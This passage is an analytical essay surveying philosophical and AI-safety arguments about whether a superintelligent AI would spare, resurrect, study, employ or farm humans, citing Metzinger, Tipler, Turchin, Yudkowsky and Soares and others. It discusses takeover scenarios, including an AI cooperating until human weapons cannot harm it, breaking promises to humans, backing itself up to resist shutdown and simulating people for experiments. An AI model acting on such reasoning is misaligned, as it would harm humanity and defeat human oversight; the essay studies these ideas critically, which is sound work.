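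5. So it should spare them, at least until it is more certain.

An AI might leave humans alone even if it thought destroying them was probably fine. Suppose it gives probability p to the claim that destroying humans would be gravely wrong, and that if the claim is true, destroying them would be as bad as losing a fraction L of the value of everything the AI could achieve. If sparing humans would mean giving up a billionth of that value, the AI should spare them whenever p × L is greater than 10⁻⁹. If p is only 1%, L must be greater than 10⁻⁷, or one ten-millionth.

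This reasoning assumes that the AI wants to act rightly. If it doesn't, it values L at zero, and p makes no difference. If an AI would destroy humanity even knowing that this was wrong, the possibility that destroying humanity is wrong gives it no reason to hold back.

Developers might give an AI the necessary motive without giving it a finished theory of ethics. *A testable approach to AI value alignment* distinguishes complete goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible, from goals that name a property the AI must still investigate. An AI that wanted to do whatever is good for humanity would have the second kind of goal. It could be wrong about what that goal required, so it would have a reason to avoid mistakes it could not correct.

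A misaligned AI might have an open-ended goal too, but that would only make it careful with things the goal might cover. An AI unsure whether staples count as paperclips might hesitate to melt down staples, but that doubt would give it no reason to spare people.

The AI might also choose a form of caution that humans would hate. It could scan everyone's brain, destroy their bodies, and reason that it had done nothing irreversible because it could run the scans later.

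Waiting can also be risky. If many wild animals suffer more than they flourish, each year the AI leaves nature alone adds suffering it can never undo. An AI trying hard to act rightly could think it risked a terrible mistake whether it preserved sentient life or ended it.

### Metzinger's benevolent AI

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagines a kind AI that decides against preserving other minds. Its developers have solved the alignment problem, so it is altruistic and respects human interests. It is also better than humans at moral reasoning, and humans recognise this. When it studies the minds on Earth, it finds that they suffer far more often than they realise, because evolution has made them deceive themselves, and that almost none of their lives contain as much good as bad.

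The AI also finds that suffering is not simply the opposite of happiness, because suffering brings an urgent need for change. This is why most people think helping someone in pain matters more than making a happy person happier. The AI concludes that by people's own values, reducing suffering should come before increasing happiness. It knows that nobody can suffer from not existing, so it judges that it would be best for all future self-conscious beings on Earth never to exist. Humans cannot accept this, because evolution has also given them what Metzinger calls "existence bias", a drive to go on living at almost any cost.

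Metzinger stresses that this is not a prediction. He also doesn't assume that moral facts exist, because his AI only tries to make people's existing moral intuitions consistent. He uses "anti-natalism" for the view that coming into existence is bad. Anti-natalists generally object to having children but do not call for killing anyone. People already alive might therefore live out their lives under such an AI, but there would be no next generation. Metzinger expects that humans would go to war with it anyway.

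Metzinger acknowledges that the AI's finding that most lives contain more bad than good might be false. Even if it is true, an AI might be able to change that by helping people alter their brains so that their lives became well worth living. Metzinger doubts that even a superintelligence could do the same for all wild animals.

In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Lukas Gloor thinks there are good reasons to prioritize reducing suffering, but he objects that the scenario leaves out people's life goals. Someone who wants to finish a novel or see her grandchildren grow up might accept a lot of suffering to do so, and she wouldn't obviously be making a mistake.

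Gloor also denies that there is only one correct way to teach an AI ethics. An AI that inferred people's values from their choices would never decide that they had a bias towards existing, because it would treat their choice to go on living as evidence of what they value. An AI that tried to work out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent would have to choose among many ways of resolving their inconsistencies. So whether a well-meaning AI reached Metzinger's conclusion would depend partly on how its makers had set it up. Gloor would prefer a compromise that people with many different values could support, and he thinks such a compromise would probably rule out universal anti-natalism.

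Metzinger's AI concludes that future generations should not exist. Gloor's objections give people reason to doubt this conclusion, but an AI could still reach it out of real concern for others. Such an AI would not want future generations to exist even if providing for them took no resources, so it would not help humans that they are so easy to keep alive.

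## Whether a powerful and well-meaning mind would reconstruct the dead

Metzinger's AI decides, out of concern for others, that there should be no new people. The same concern might lead another AI to want to bring back the dead. Roughly a hundred billion humans have lived, and nearly all of them died before anyone could have scanned or preserved their brains. If death was bad for them, an AI with vast resources might think it ought to undo the harm. But it would have to learn enough about them to rebuild them.

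### A duty to one's ancestors

The nineteenth-century Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov thought that people had a duty to resurrect their ancestors and could do it with technology. In *You Only Live Twice*, Alexey Turchin extends the duty to everyone. If he brought back one person, she would be lonely, and would owe the same duty to her parents and other dead relatives. They would owe it to theirs, and so on, until everyone who had ever lived was alive again, and perhaps the animals too.

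An AI has no ancestors in Fedorov's sense, so it would have to take up the duty to resurrect ancestors on behalf of people it cared about. It might do this if it wanted those people to have what they want. Hardly anyone alive today misses a particular person who died in 1400, but a revived grandmother might miss her own mother, who might miss hers, and so on back through the generations.

An AI that only wanted to create as much happiness as possible would have less reason to reconstruct the dead. Turchin considers the objection that it would do better to make new, healthy people than to rebuild the dead and help them adjust. He replies that we look after the terminally ill, although it would be cheaper to pay surrogate mothers to bear healthy children. But unlike the dead, the terminally ill will suffer if we neglect them. His better reply is that people love particular people, so a widow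 who wants her husband back won't accept a happier stranger in his place.

*Resurrection through simulation*, an online essay, similarly argues that people value themselves most, then their families, then their acquaintances and then people who vaguely resemble them. Descendants who could create anyone would probably start with the dead they had loved. They might also have to recreate many others, because simulating one person's life requires simulating some of the people she met.

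### Tipler's final minds

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec suggested that far more capable minds could reconstruct people from the past by simulating them. In *The Omega Point as Eschaton* (1989), the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler looked for a universe in which such minds would never run out of computing power. He treated a person as a computer program, so anything that could run that program could bring the person back.

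Tipler bases his argument on a universe that stops expanding and collapses. Most such universes shrink at different rates in different directions, which makes the radiation hotter in some directions than in others. Living things could draw energy from this temperature difference, as a steam engine does from the difference between its boiler and the cooler air. Tipler calculates that they could do an infinite amount of computing before the end, which he calls the Omega Point. The collapse would take a finite time by the clock, but the minds in it would think faster and faster and never have a last thought. Simulating everyone who had ever lived would eventually take only a tiny share of their computing power.

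Tipler thinks the minds of the far future would resurrect the dead partly to learn. They would have to seek total knowledge in order to survive, including full knowledge of every past life. He believes a perfect simulation of a life is itself alive, so studying us closely enough would resurrect us. He also expects them to treat us well, because survival near the end of the universe would require more and more cooperation, which usually goes with altruism, and because being good to us would take hardly more resources than being cruel.

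Wanting knowledge would not make the final minds kind. A historian who wanted to know what the Black Death was like would have a reason to simulate it, but no reason to give the victims anything afterwards. Cooperation is also a weak basis for kindness to the dead, because the final minds would need to cooperate with each other, not with us. Tipler admits that simulated people could neither enforce their immortality nor offer anything in return for it. Kindness might take few more resources than cruelty, but leaving the dead alone would take the fewest. His conclusion therefore depends mostly on his suggestion that whoever makes the choice may be "basically good".

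In 1994, Tipler expanded his Omega Point theory into a book, *The Physics of Immortality*. In a passage that *Colonising the Galaxies* quotes, he promised to explain the "physical mechanism of the universal resurrection". A review in the London Review of Books described the Omega Point as uniting an infinite collection of "loving minds".

In his 1989 article, Tipler presented the universe's collapse as a prediction that observations could test. In 1998, two teams of astronomers reported that distant exploding stars were fainter, and therefore farther away, than they would be if gravity were slowing the expansion of the universe. This meant that the expansion is speeding up. If dark energy keeps a constant density, the universe will never collapse and there will be no Omega Point.

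The discovery also undermines Tipler's account of how the final minds would learn about us. Light that left the Earth in 1800 is now more than two hundred light years away, and nothing can catch up with it. In his collapsing universe, all light eventually converges on the Omega Point, so the final minds could read the past from it. In a universe that expands forever, the information would scatter and never come together again. Tipler acknowledged that this would happen in an infinite universe, and that he had ignored the matter that would block or scramble the light on its way.

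The recent hints that dark energy is weakening give Tipler's theory little support, because it requires a rare kind of collapse in which no region ever loses contact with another, and it requires life to have spread through the whole universe before the end. Giulio Prisco, writing for the emerging-technology think tank IEET, uses the name "Soft Tiplerianism" for a looser hope of resurrection without a specific proposal for achieving it.

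### What the records leave out

Tipler proposed that if the final minds could not recover the information they needed, they could simulate every human who could possibly have existed. He estimated that human genes allow about 10 to the power of a million different people, and that each person's brain could hold any of 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ sets of memories. The second number has about 300 trillion digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80, so no AI with finite resources could try all the possibilities.

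Such an AI would have to work from evidence. Turchin suggests that it collect everything that survives, including archives, photographs, people's memories and DNA from graves, furniture or soil. It would then simulate all of human history, steering events to match the evidence, so that Homer, for example, writes the *Iliad*. Turchin thinks simulating everyone together would be more efficient than doing so one person at a time, because the AI could learn about many minds from one piece of evidence. If it knew that a town had a tower, it could infer that everyone who lived there knew about the tower.

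Suppose the AI wants to bring back a woman who died in 1890 and left a thousand letters of about 2,000 characters each. English is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit of information (the answer to one yes-or-no question), so the letters hold about two million bits. If the AI also has a lock of her hair, Tipler's estimate of the number of possible genomes implies that her DNA adds about three million more. He puts the capacity of a human brain at 10¹⁵ bits, about 200 million times as much as the letters and the DNA together.

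The AI would not need all of this information, because much of what her brain held, such as how to walk and speak English, was shared with many other people. But even if only one bit in a million was unique to her, that would still be a billion bits, 200 times what the evidence provides.

Suppose the AI is much luckier than that and has only a thousand independent yes-or-no questions left to settle, such as whether she ever forgave her sister. Each open question doubles the number of possible women who fit the evidence, so a thousand questions leave 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. If the AI could guess each answer with 90% accuracy, it would get about 900 right, but its chance of getting them all right would be about one in 6 × 10⁴⁵. It could probably produce someone very like her, but almost certainly not an exact match.

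A more intelligent AI could use the evidence better and leave fewer questions open. But if two different lives would have left exactly the same traces, no AI, however intelligent, could tell which one the person had lived. Turchin gives the example of the Russian tsar Alexander I, who may or may not have taken part in the plot to kill his father.

*Resurrection through simulation* replies to a related worry, that history is chaotic and we cannot forecast even the weather more than a few weeks ahead. It argues that the AI would be filling in a past it partly knew, which is easier than predicting an unknown future. This is a good reason to think the AI could produce a realistic 1890, but many versions of 1890 would be realistic, and the AI might not produce the one the woman lived in.

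If the brain's structure stores memories, an AI could read them directly from a dead person's well-preserved brain, and might have to guess only where the brain was damaged. As *Resurrection through simulation* notes, every accurate simulation of that person's life would have to end with the brain the AI had scanned. Turchin and Chernyakov's *Classification of Approaches to Technological Resurrection* describes cryonics, which preserves the dead at very low temperatures, as the best-known approach to resurrection. It also discusses indirect mind uploading, in which people collect data about themselves for a future AI to use. Someone who recorded every day on video would leave far more evidence than someone who left only a bundle of letters, but the AI would still have to infer what they never said or showed.

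Turchin has a more speculative proposal for reconstructing people who left too little evidence. He imagines that Bob remembers a dead friend only as John S., who was either John Smith or John Simpson. Bob tosses a quantum coin to choose which of them to create. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, both results happen, so Bob creates Smith in one branch of the universe and Simpson in another. If his friend was Smith, Smith comes back in only half of Bob's futures.

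But suppose another universe contains a copy of Bob who has the same memories but whose friend was John Simpson. The copy also tosses a coin and creates Smith in half of his future. Across the two universes, Smith comes back as much as he would if each Bob had known the right name. The Bobs benefit each other without communicating, because each can predict what the other will do. This is called acausal trade.

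For the woman with a thousand open questions, the same scheme would need about 10³⁰¹ universes. It would also fail if there were no multiverse, or if too many of the other Bobs left the work to someone else. Even if it succeeded, Bob might spend the rest of his life with Simpson while Smith came back in a universe he could never visit.

### Whether the copy would be the same person

Even if the AI got every detail right, it might not bring anyone back. Tipler quotes the philosopher Antony Flew, who thought the result would be only a replica, and that punishing it for what "the old Antony Flew" had done would be as unfair as punishing one identical twin for what the other did.

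Tipler replies that identical twins have very different memories, and that two beings with the same genes and the same memories are the same person. He says that if he used a word-processing program without paying for it, no court would accept the excuse that his copy was not the original. But this example shows only that we count two copies as the same program, and we may have reason to count people differently. Two perfect replicas of Flew could not both be the man who died, just as the two people in Parfit's case of the divided brain could not both be the original patient.

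In the comments on *Resurrection through simulation*, one reader questions whether a reconstructed mind would be the original person, a doubt that even someone who believes in uploading might share. A scan of your brain causes the upload to have your memories, but a process with no connection to you might produce the same memories by coincidence, and it is unclear why the result would be you. Another commenter replies that identical computer files are the same whatever their history. Also, an AI that reconstructed the Earth's history would not rely on coincidence alone.

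That last point holds only where the AI has evidence. If the woman wrote about her wedding and the AI gave her replica a memory of it, then the wedding helped to cause the memory. But if the AI guessed at random whether she had forgiven her sister, and was right, nothing that happened between the sisters caused the replica's memory.

Turchin thinks a copy is probably the original if there are no souls. A copy passes his test if the person could not tell from the inside whether they were the copy or the original, even if they could somehow compare their experiences with the other's. The test needs this comparison because each of the 10³⁰¹ women who fit the evidence would sincerely believe she was the one who died in 1890. But nobody could make the comparison after the original was dead. Turchin regards the problem of identity as unsolved and recommends preserving as much data about people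 as possible.

### Relief for people who suffered long ago

If copies can continue a person's life, an AI might be able to help people at the worst moments of their past as well as after their deaths. In *Back to the Future*, Turchin was disturbed by the memory of a girl he had heard screaming as she died in a fire, and asked whether anything could still be done for people like her.

Suppose a woman is in agony in a fire. Far in the future, a benevolent AI creates a thousand copies of her mind as it might be a moment later, when she remembers the pain but it has stopped or greatly eased. The original is still burning, so 1,001 next moments follow the first, and she is safe in a thousand of them. Turchin concludes that she should expect relief with a probability of about 99.9%. A single copy each second would eventually be enough too, because her chance of still being in the fire would halve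 each time and fall to one in 1,024 after ten seconds. The AI would then give each copy a long and happy life.

The proposal works only if a later experience can be hers merely because it includes the right memories, with no physical process connecting it to her body. It also relies on a controversial assumption about self-location, the problem of working out where one is when several people have the same evidence. Turchin assumes that she should reason as if her next moment were a random pick from all the candidates, wherever and whenever they exist. He notes that other theories might give different results, and suggests that someone in agony might give the method a 10% to 50% chance of working.

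The AI would not know exactly who had suffered or what they had felt, so it would have to create continuations for every possible sufferer. Turchin therefore assumes that everything possible exists somewhere and that many benevolent AIs divide the work. The benevolent AIs must greatly outnumber any cruel ones, which could use the same method to return people to suffering.

An earlier version, *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, had a more obvious problem, because the AI copied the moment of agony itself a thousand times and relieved the copies afterwards. (S-risks are risks of suffering on a vast scale, and indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about where or when one is.) Turchin admitted that the copying would multiply the suffering by a thousand, though he thought very brief pain might matter less. His critics were not satisfied, and he changed the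 method so that the AI copies only the moment after the agony.

This removes most of the new suffering but none of the original suffering. The one moment of agony from before the AI acted remains, alongside a thousand moments of relief. One commenter objected that the person "still experienced suffering", and that the AI could do as much good by creating happy people with no connection to her. Turchin replied that relief from agony is a great happiness. But the commenter pointed out that an AI could give a new person the same feeling by making them believe they had just been rescued.

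Whether the AI has rescued the girl depends entirely on the assumptions about identity and self-location. If they are false, she still burned to death, and the AI has made a thousand other people who remember it. Turchin opposes forcing an AI to adopt his method before the AI is superintelligent and has proved benevolent, and he warns that a mistake could cause the kind of suffering the method is meant to cure.

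### Rescue simulations

Some people hope that we are already living in a rescue simulation, run by a benevolent mind to give us an afterlife. In the version Turchin describes, the AI would record each person's mind at death and move it to a second simulation, perhaps modelled on the heaven the person expected. It would then gradually explain what had happened and teach them to live in their new world.

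It is hard to see why a benevolent AI would make people live through cancer and war first. Turchin answers that it may have no other way to find out who they were. His example is someone who has a toothache all night and must then decide whether to pay for an implant. If no record of the decision survives, the AI could simulate the whole night to see what the person chose. It could instead skip the night and pick an answer at random, but then it might produce a slightly different person. In general, the more suffering it skips, the less accurate the copy may be.

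This reply assumes that the AI cannot work out how pain affects someone without causing it. Turchin himself proposes an exception for unbearable suffering, such as burning to death. The AI would switch off the person's experience and calculate the effects on their mind. If it could do this for burns, it could presumably do it for a toothache, and a kind AI would seem to have strong reason to. The exception also requires false memories. Many people remember pain so terrible that they wanted to die, and on this theory they never felt it. Anyone currently in unbearable pain has good evidence that they are not in such a simulation.

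Tipler thinks a resurrected person need not repeat any of the past. The final minds could start the simulation with the person's memories from the moment of death, in a young and healthy body. He also thinks that enough computing power would let them calculate the results of an action without anyone experiencing them. He argues that we must live this life first as a matter of logical necessity, because any simulation indistinguishable from us has to go through it. That may explain why the first life has to happen, but it gives the final minds no reason to run it again.

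An AI that used trial and error might have to repeat the suffering many times. If it ran history at random and kept only a run that matched 20 independent yes-or-no facts, it would need about a million attempts on average. The people in the failed attempts would also suffer, and they would not be the people it was trying to save. Turchin's AI could avoid much of this by steering events or working backwards from what it knew, but the more it could infer, the less it would need to simulate anyone's pain.

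*Resurrection through simulation* argues that even repeating a whole life, suffering included, could be worth it. Most people would rather live with the suffering they have than not exist, and finite suffering might count for little against a long and joyful afterlife. This is a fair reply to the view that the AI should never bring back the dead, but it doesn't show that the AI should make them suffer first if it could give them the same afterlife without the suffering.

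The best case for rescue simulations is therefore narrow. It requires an AI that cares about the particular people who died, believes that an accurate copy would be the same person, and can make one only by simulating their lives. If the AI only wanted people to be happy, it could create new people in pleasant worlds. Those worlds might also take less computing power than ours, with its complicated physics and long history. If benevolent simulators are common, most of the people they create may live in such worlds, so the fact that we don't is some evidence that no benevolent simulator created us.

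Some people would not want to come back. Turchin suggests that an AI could divide such a person in two, keep the part that wanted to live and turn off the other. Someone might refuse because she was afraid of waking up under the control of a cruel AI. Turchin argues that refusing would make that outcome more likely, since only kind AIs would respect her refusal. He concludes that a kind AI should probably disregard it.

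## What other minds could be useful for

An AI that cared about nobody might still keep people for the same reason farmers keep bees. Honeybees pollinate crops, and no machine yet does this as cheaply, so beekeepers feed them, treat them for parasites and truck them from orchard to orchard. Horses lost most of this protection once engines could pull a load for less. Humans' safety would therefore depend less on what they can do than on whether the AI could get the same thing another way using fewer resources. They would not have to be very useful, because keeping them might take less than a billionth of the AI's resources.

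### Something to study

When Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023, he hoped that an AI built to understand the universe would be safe because it was curious. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes him as saying that such an AI would be on our side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that wiping people out would be far less interesting than watching them "grow and prosper". Patel asked whether humans were really the most interesting thing an AI could make out of the same atoms. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would yield only a tiny number of extra robots, all alike, and the AI would lose the chance to see how humans develop. He added that "these things are only probabilities".

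The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote in an essay, Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017), that some AIs would remain fascinated with life "at least as long as they don't fully understand it", but he expected most of them to care more about the opportunities for robots in space. He also told the consulting firm BCG that superintelligent AIs would mostly be interested in one another, and "not so much in frogs and humans and ants". The title of an interview with him in The Hindu, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), sounds more hopeful than either statement.

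Schmidhuber's own research suggests why the interest would fade. He designs programs with what he calls artificial curiosity. They earn rewards by inventing and solving problems they could not solve before, and gain nothing more from a problem once they have solved it. A superintelligence that worked the same way would lose interest in humans once it had nothing left to learn from them, which would happen quickly.

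Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might not bother with humans at all. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, from their online supplement, considers an AI whose only goal is to find simple explanations for what it observes, as Schmidhuber once proposed. Human art and science contain patterns it could explain. But a random-number program can turn one short number, its seed, into an endless stream of complicated output. The AI could build huge numbers of machines to run such programs, then watch their output and look up the seeds. Each seed would be a simple explanation for a lot of data, and the AI could collect these explanations far faster than by talking to people. Yudkowsky made this argument to Schmidhuber after a talk in 2009.

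The objection works against the goal as stated, but an AI rewarded for learning might soon stop learning much from these machines too, because after the first few it would know how they all worked. It would then need new kinds of problems, but mathematics could supply those without any people.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an AI to natural selection, which also produces solutions that humans would not have chosen. In the late 1970s, the biologist Michael Wade and his colleagues bred beetles in groups, favouring the groups whose numbers grew slowly. Some beetles laid fewer eggs, some matured later, and some became cannibals that ate larvae, but none learned to eat less.

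An AI would also need information for practical purposes, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny that it would have to be curious to get it. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, they suggest that it could weigh the likely usefulness of a piece of information against the effort of finding it. For example, someone who digs up an odd patch of soil on a whim may find buried treasure. An AI could notice that such whims sometimes lead to valuable finds and adopt a policy of checking odd patches whenever that was easy, without enjoying it.

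They allow that training might leave an AI with a love of discovery for its own sake, but think the AI might well replace this with the more efficient calculation. This fits badly with their argument on the same page that an AI, like Dung's paperclip-maker, would not want to change its goals. An AI that valued discovery for its own sake would want to keep valuing it, and might give up curiosity only if it saw curiosity as a tool.

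*Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) proposes a more specific use for knowledge about humans. An AI that expands into space might meet AIs built by other species, and it could prepare by working out how civilisations like ours arise and what kinds of AI they tend to build. Chakrabarti (2025) likewise describes humanity as a rare example of an advanced species produced by evolution. An asteroid or a random number generator could not provide this information. But Turchin expects the AI to get it by simulating the human past, which would require good records of people more than the people themselves.

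### Labour and trade

Humans might also work for the AI, or sell it things. Economists have a famous reason to think that even the strongest party gains by trading with the weakest, which is David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. Yudkowsky explains it with two imaginary countries, one of which is better at making everything:

| Hours needed to make | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
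| 15 buns | 4 | 10 |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours (18 for the hot dogs and 8 for the buns) and Sylvania needs 50 (30 for the hot dogs and 20 for the buns). Suppose Freedonia offers Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, which takes 16 + 9 = 25 hours, and Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, which takes 45 hours. Both countries get the same food for less work.

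Freedonia and Sylvania both gain from trade because they give up different numbers of buns to make a hot dog. Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it spends on one hot dog, and Sylvania could make 1.5 in the time it spends on one. Both benefit if a hot dog trades for anything between 1.5 and 2.25 buns, and in Yudkowsky's example it trades for two.

On the same figures, the weaker side might gain little from trade. If Freedonia became a million times faster at making both foods, making a hot dog would still take it as long as making 2.25 buns, so it would never pay more than 2.25 buns for one. A Sylvanian can make either one hot dog or one and a half buns in an hour, so trade could raise a Sylvanian's hourly pay, measured in buns, by at most half. If food and shelter came to cost more than a Sylvanian could earn this way, the Sylvanians would starve despite gaining from trade.

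The Sylvanians might not even keep their farms. If Freedonia's machines could grow a million times as much on the same land, the Sylvanians could live very well on the rent, but only if Freedonia had to pay it. Yudkowsky observes that Europeans could sometimes gain more by taking Native Americans' land than by leaving it to them and trading.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* agrees with his conclusion but argues that he puts the problem in the wrong place. Ricardo's model compares trading with being left alone, so it assumes that each side owns itself and can refuse to trade. Horses never had that choice. In a version of the model where one country's dictator conquers the other, he still gains by dividing the work efficiently, but the conquered people benefit only if he wants them to. If humans could do something better than a superintelligence, the superintelligence could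 probably force them to do it.

*We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) questions the common assumption that the powerful have no reason to trade with the weak. Ants could do useful work for us, such as cleaning floors or the insides of pipes, and would accept very little in return. Grace thinks we don't hire them because we can't tell them what we want. An AI could talk to us, so it wouldn't have this problem. But unlike us with ants, a superintelligence might be able to turn our food and homes into something that does our work better, using very few resources.

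The economist Noah Smith gives a stronger reason to expect paid work for humans, though *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* (Am I Stronger Yet?) disputes it. He argues that something, perhaps chip manufacturing, will always limit how much AI there can be. If every chip is busy with work more valuable than sweeping floors, it makes sense to leave the floors to humans, even though the AI would sweep them better. This may well hold for some years in an economy that humans still control. But a superintelligence that owned everything would compare a human sweeper with whatever else it could build and run with the materials and energy that the human uses. Engines replaced horses even in jobs where an engine was only slightly better, because factories could make more engines.

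In a later essay, *AI* (2026), Grace describes the coming supply of substitutes for human thinking, calling AI "the industrialization of cognitive labor". Until recently nearly all useful thinking came from human brains, which are slow to multiply and expensive to hire.

People's physical labour might stay useful to an AI for longer than their thinking. An AI that had just taken over would need people to run power stations and repair machines until it had enough robots. Turchin suggests that it might also use human brains as computers, since they need so little energy, or have people sort rubbish. He admits that very small machines could probably sort rubbish more efficiently, and that once the AI no longer needed its workers, they would be "a form of garbage". He hopes that killing them would then take more effort than their atoms were worth, but this would not protect them if the AI's industry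 ruined the climate as a side effect.

Humans could try to make a bargain while the AI still needed them, trading help now for safety later. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI would break it. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, they compare humans to customers who cannot tell a working used car from a broken one. If buyers could tell the difference, a dealer would have a reason to be honest with them. Humans cannot inspect a young AI to see whether the superintelligence it becomes will keep its word, so an AI that intends to cheat them loses nothing by promising. Europeans broke many of their treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist.

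### Keeping people in reserve

Even if an AI could think of no use for humans, it might expect to find one later. Like an AI with moral doubts, it would then have a reason to wait. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". If there were a one-in-a-million chance that living humans would help the AI achieve a thousandth more than it otherwise could, keeping them alive would be worth a billionth of what it could otherwise achieve. On Greenblatt's estimates, that would be enough to preserve the whole Earth.

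The calculation counts a benefit of keeping people alive only if the AI could not get it in another way, and stored scans would provide most of those benefits. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a rough model of one brain takes up about 10,000 terabytes, and Turchin thinks that a few milligrams of advanced memory could hold exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes). If a milligram held one exabyte, scans of everyone alive would weigh about 80 kilograms. Turchin estimates that keeping people alive in space stations would take at least ten tonnes of material each, or about 80 billion tonnes for everyone, a trillion times the weight of the scans.

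Living people would still have an advantage over scans as a reserve, because a scan might leave out something that mattered and the AI might not find out until it tried to run it. But the AI could guard against this by keeping a small group of people alive alongside the scans. Turchin points out that this would need only a single space base of a few thousand tonnes. Beyond a certain number, each extra person would add very little to the AI's options.

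Chakrabarti gives a reason to keep far more people. Among many billions there may be a few who produce ideas unlike anyone else's, and those few depend on the civilisation that the others sustain. An AI might therefore want humanity as a second way of thinking, in case its own had gaps. This could be valuable early on, while the AI still made mistakes that humans could spot. But a mature superintelligence could design many kinds of mind to check its work, and it is hard to see why ours would be the best choice.

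Humans could also serve as a more literal fallback. If a software fault or a war with another AI shut down every machine on Earth, surviving humans might rebuild the machines. But they would be more likely to build an AI that shared their goals than to restore the old one. An AI whose goal was to make paperclips would do better to bury sealed copies of itself in several places, including other planets, which would then resume making paperclips.

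The AI would also have to consider the risk that the people in reserve might build a rival. Turchin replies that trying to kill everyone would also be dangerous for a young AI, because humans would resist and might shut it down. He thinks it would be safer for the AI to cooperate with them until no human weapon could harm it, and by then it would not need to kill them to protect itself. This argument is sound for an AI that isn't sure it would win, but it wouldn't sway a superintelligence that was sure. One that had already won would still need some reason to tolerate even a small risk.

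### Letters to a future AI

Turchin made most of these suggestions directly to the AI in *Message to Any Future AI*, an open letter of about forty arguments that he hopes an AI will read online before it becomes a superintelligence. He accepts that a superintelligence could work out all the arguments itself but fears that it might do so too late. Besides offering human labour and information, he promises to compensate the AI for his atoms, with paperclips if it wants them. He also suggests that it might sell stored minds to aliens and that someone might be testing it in a simulation. He asks it, if it must kill humanity, to do so painlessly and reversibly by freezing or scanning people's brains.

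In return, Turchin wants the AI to use a millionth of its resources to behave as a benevolent AI would, which is a hundred thousand times the share he calculates for keeping everyone alive in space. He also asserts, without much argument, that it is safe to value humans at 1% of all the resources an AI could have. He estimates only around a 1% chance that his letter, or a more sophisticated one, would make an unsafe AI safer.

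James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller published a similar appeal in 2023. They told the AI that respect for human property would make other AIs more willing to trust it in business, and that it might have misunderstood its own goals. They also offered it more training data, which most people would be happy to produce in exchange for survival, and asked for a few centuries to find a way to be valuable to it.

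One reader replied as an AI that wanted only to make squiggles. It would probably keep humans while it was unsure whether they could help, since they used so few resources, but this uncertainty would stop protecting them once it eventually worked out the best way to make squiggles. This seems right about the option value of keeping humans, which shrinks as the AI learns. Another reader worried that an AI persuaded by these arguments might keep people alive without giving them lives worth living. A more sympathetic reader thought there was a small chance that such letters would slightly improve an AI's goals as part of its training text. The letters would then work by changing what the AI wanted, not by convincing an indifferent AI that people were useful.

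Chakrabarti revised the 2023 letter in response to comments and called the attempt "quixotic". In the new version, Chakrabarti asks the AI to protect the Earth's ecosystems as well as humans. Chakrabarti also warns that resurrecting people might take more resources than sparing them, and that people the AI had killed and brought back would be less inclined to trust it. This loss of trust might not matter to an AI that needed nothing from those people.

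### How an AI would treat minds it only used

If the AI found a use for other minds, it would have a reason to preserve whatever made them useful, but not necessarily to make them happy. Honeybees do fairly well because they are useful to people, although beekeepers take their honey and often replace it with sugar syrup. Chickens are the most numerous birds on Earth because people eat them, and most of those raised for meat live in crowded sheds for about six weeks. Turchin quotes a Reddit user who imagines humans as livestock in a "nice sheltered environment", producing some kind of information that the AI wants. The user thinks the worst realistic case is an AI that farms people for brain tissue.

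Being used for research could be worse than being farmed. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies usually fare badly. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of happy, healthy rats out of curiosity, but once they saw the results, they went back to experiments such as testing how long a rat would struggle before it drowned. A curious AI might likewise let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. In response to Musk's plan, Fortune (2023) recalled Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer destroys humanity but keeps five people alive to torture, for amusement or revenge.

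An AI could experiment on simulated people, so it would not need to keep any living ones for that purpose. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes an AI that runs trillions of detailed simulations of humans to understand their psychology. It would put them in different situations, record their reactions and delete them when they were no longer useful, much as scientists kill laboratory rats at the end of an experiment. If the simulated people were conscious, this would be mind crime on an enormous scale and could be one of the worst things that had ever happened, although from outside it would look like a computer doing a calculation.

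Whether simulated people would suffer depends on how much detail the AI needed. To predict traffic, it could use simulated drivers as simple as those in a computer game, which presumably feel nothing. To predict how people behave when they are grieving or in pain, it might need to simulate most of what happens in a human brain. On Chalmers's functionalist view, those simulations would probably be conscious. So the uses that give an AI the strongest reason to create accurate human minds may also be the most likely to cause suffering. The AI would also have little reason to stop at one simulation for each of the eight billion people alive, since it could run the same person through a thousand disasters to compare the results.

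Some kinds of research would require people to live fairly normally. Frightened animals often give misleading results, and an AI that wanted to see how human civilisation develops on its own would have to leave it mostly alone. Musk probably has this kind of research in mind, and of all the uses in this section it would be the best for humans. But an observer who wanted an undisturbed history would also choose not to prevent wars, famines and epidemics, because they are part of what it is studying.

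Many countries require scientists to relieve laboratory animals' pain when doing so won't spoil the results, and ethics committees reject some experiments. People made those rules because enough of them cared about the animals, even when this slowed the research. An AI that valued its subjects only for the data would have no reason to make such rules.

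## How other civilisations might judge an AI by its treatment of weaker minds

An AI that felt nothing for humans might still treat them well if someone powerful cared about them, as the public cares about laboratory animals. After an AI takeover, nobody on Earth would have that power, so writers who make this argument appeal to other civilisations. The argument builds on the more general claim that treating others well is good policy for almost any agent.

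### Why it pays to treat equals well

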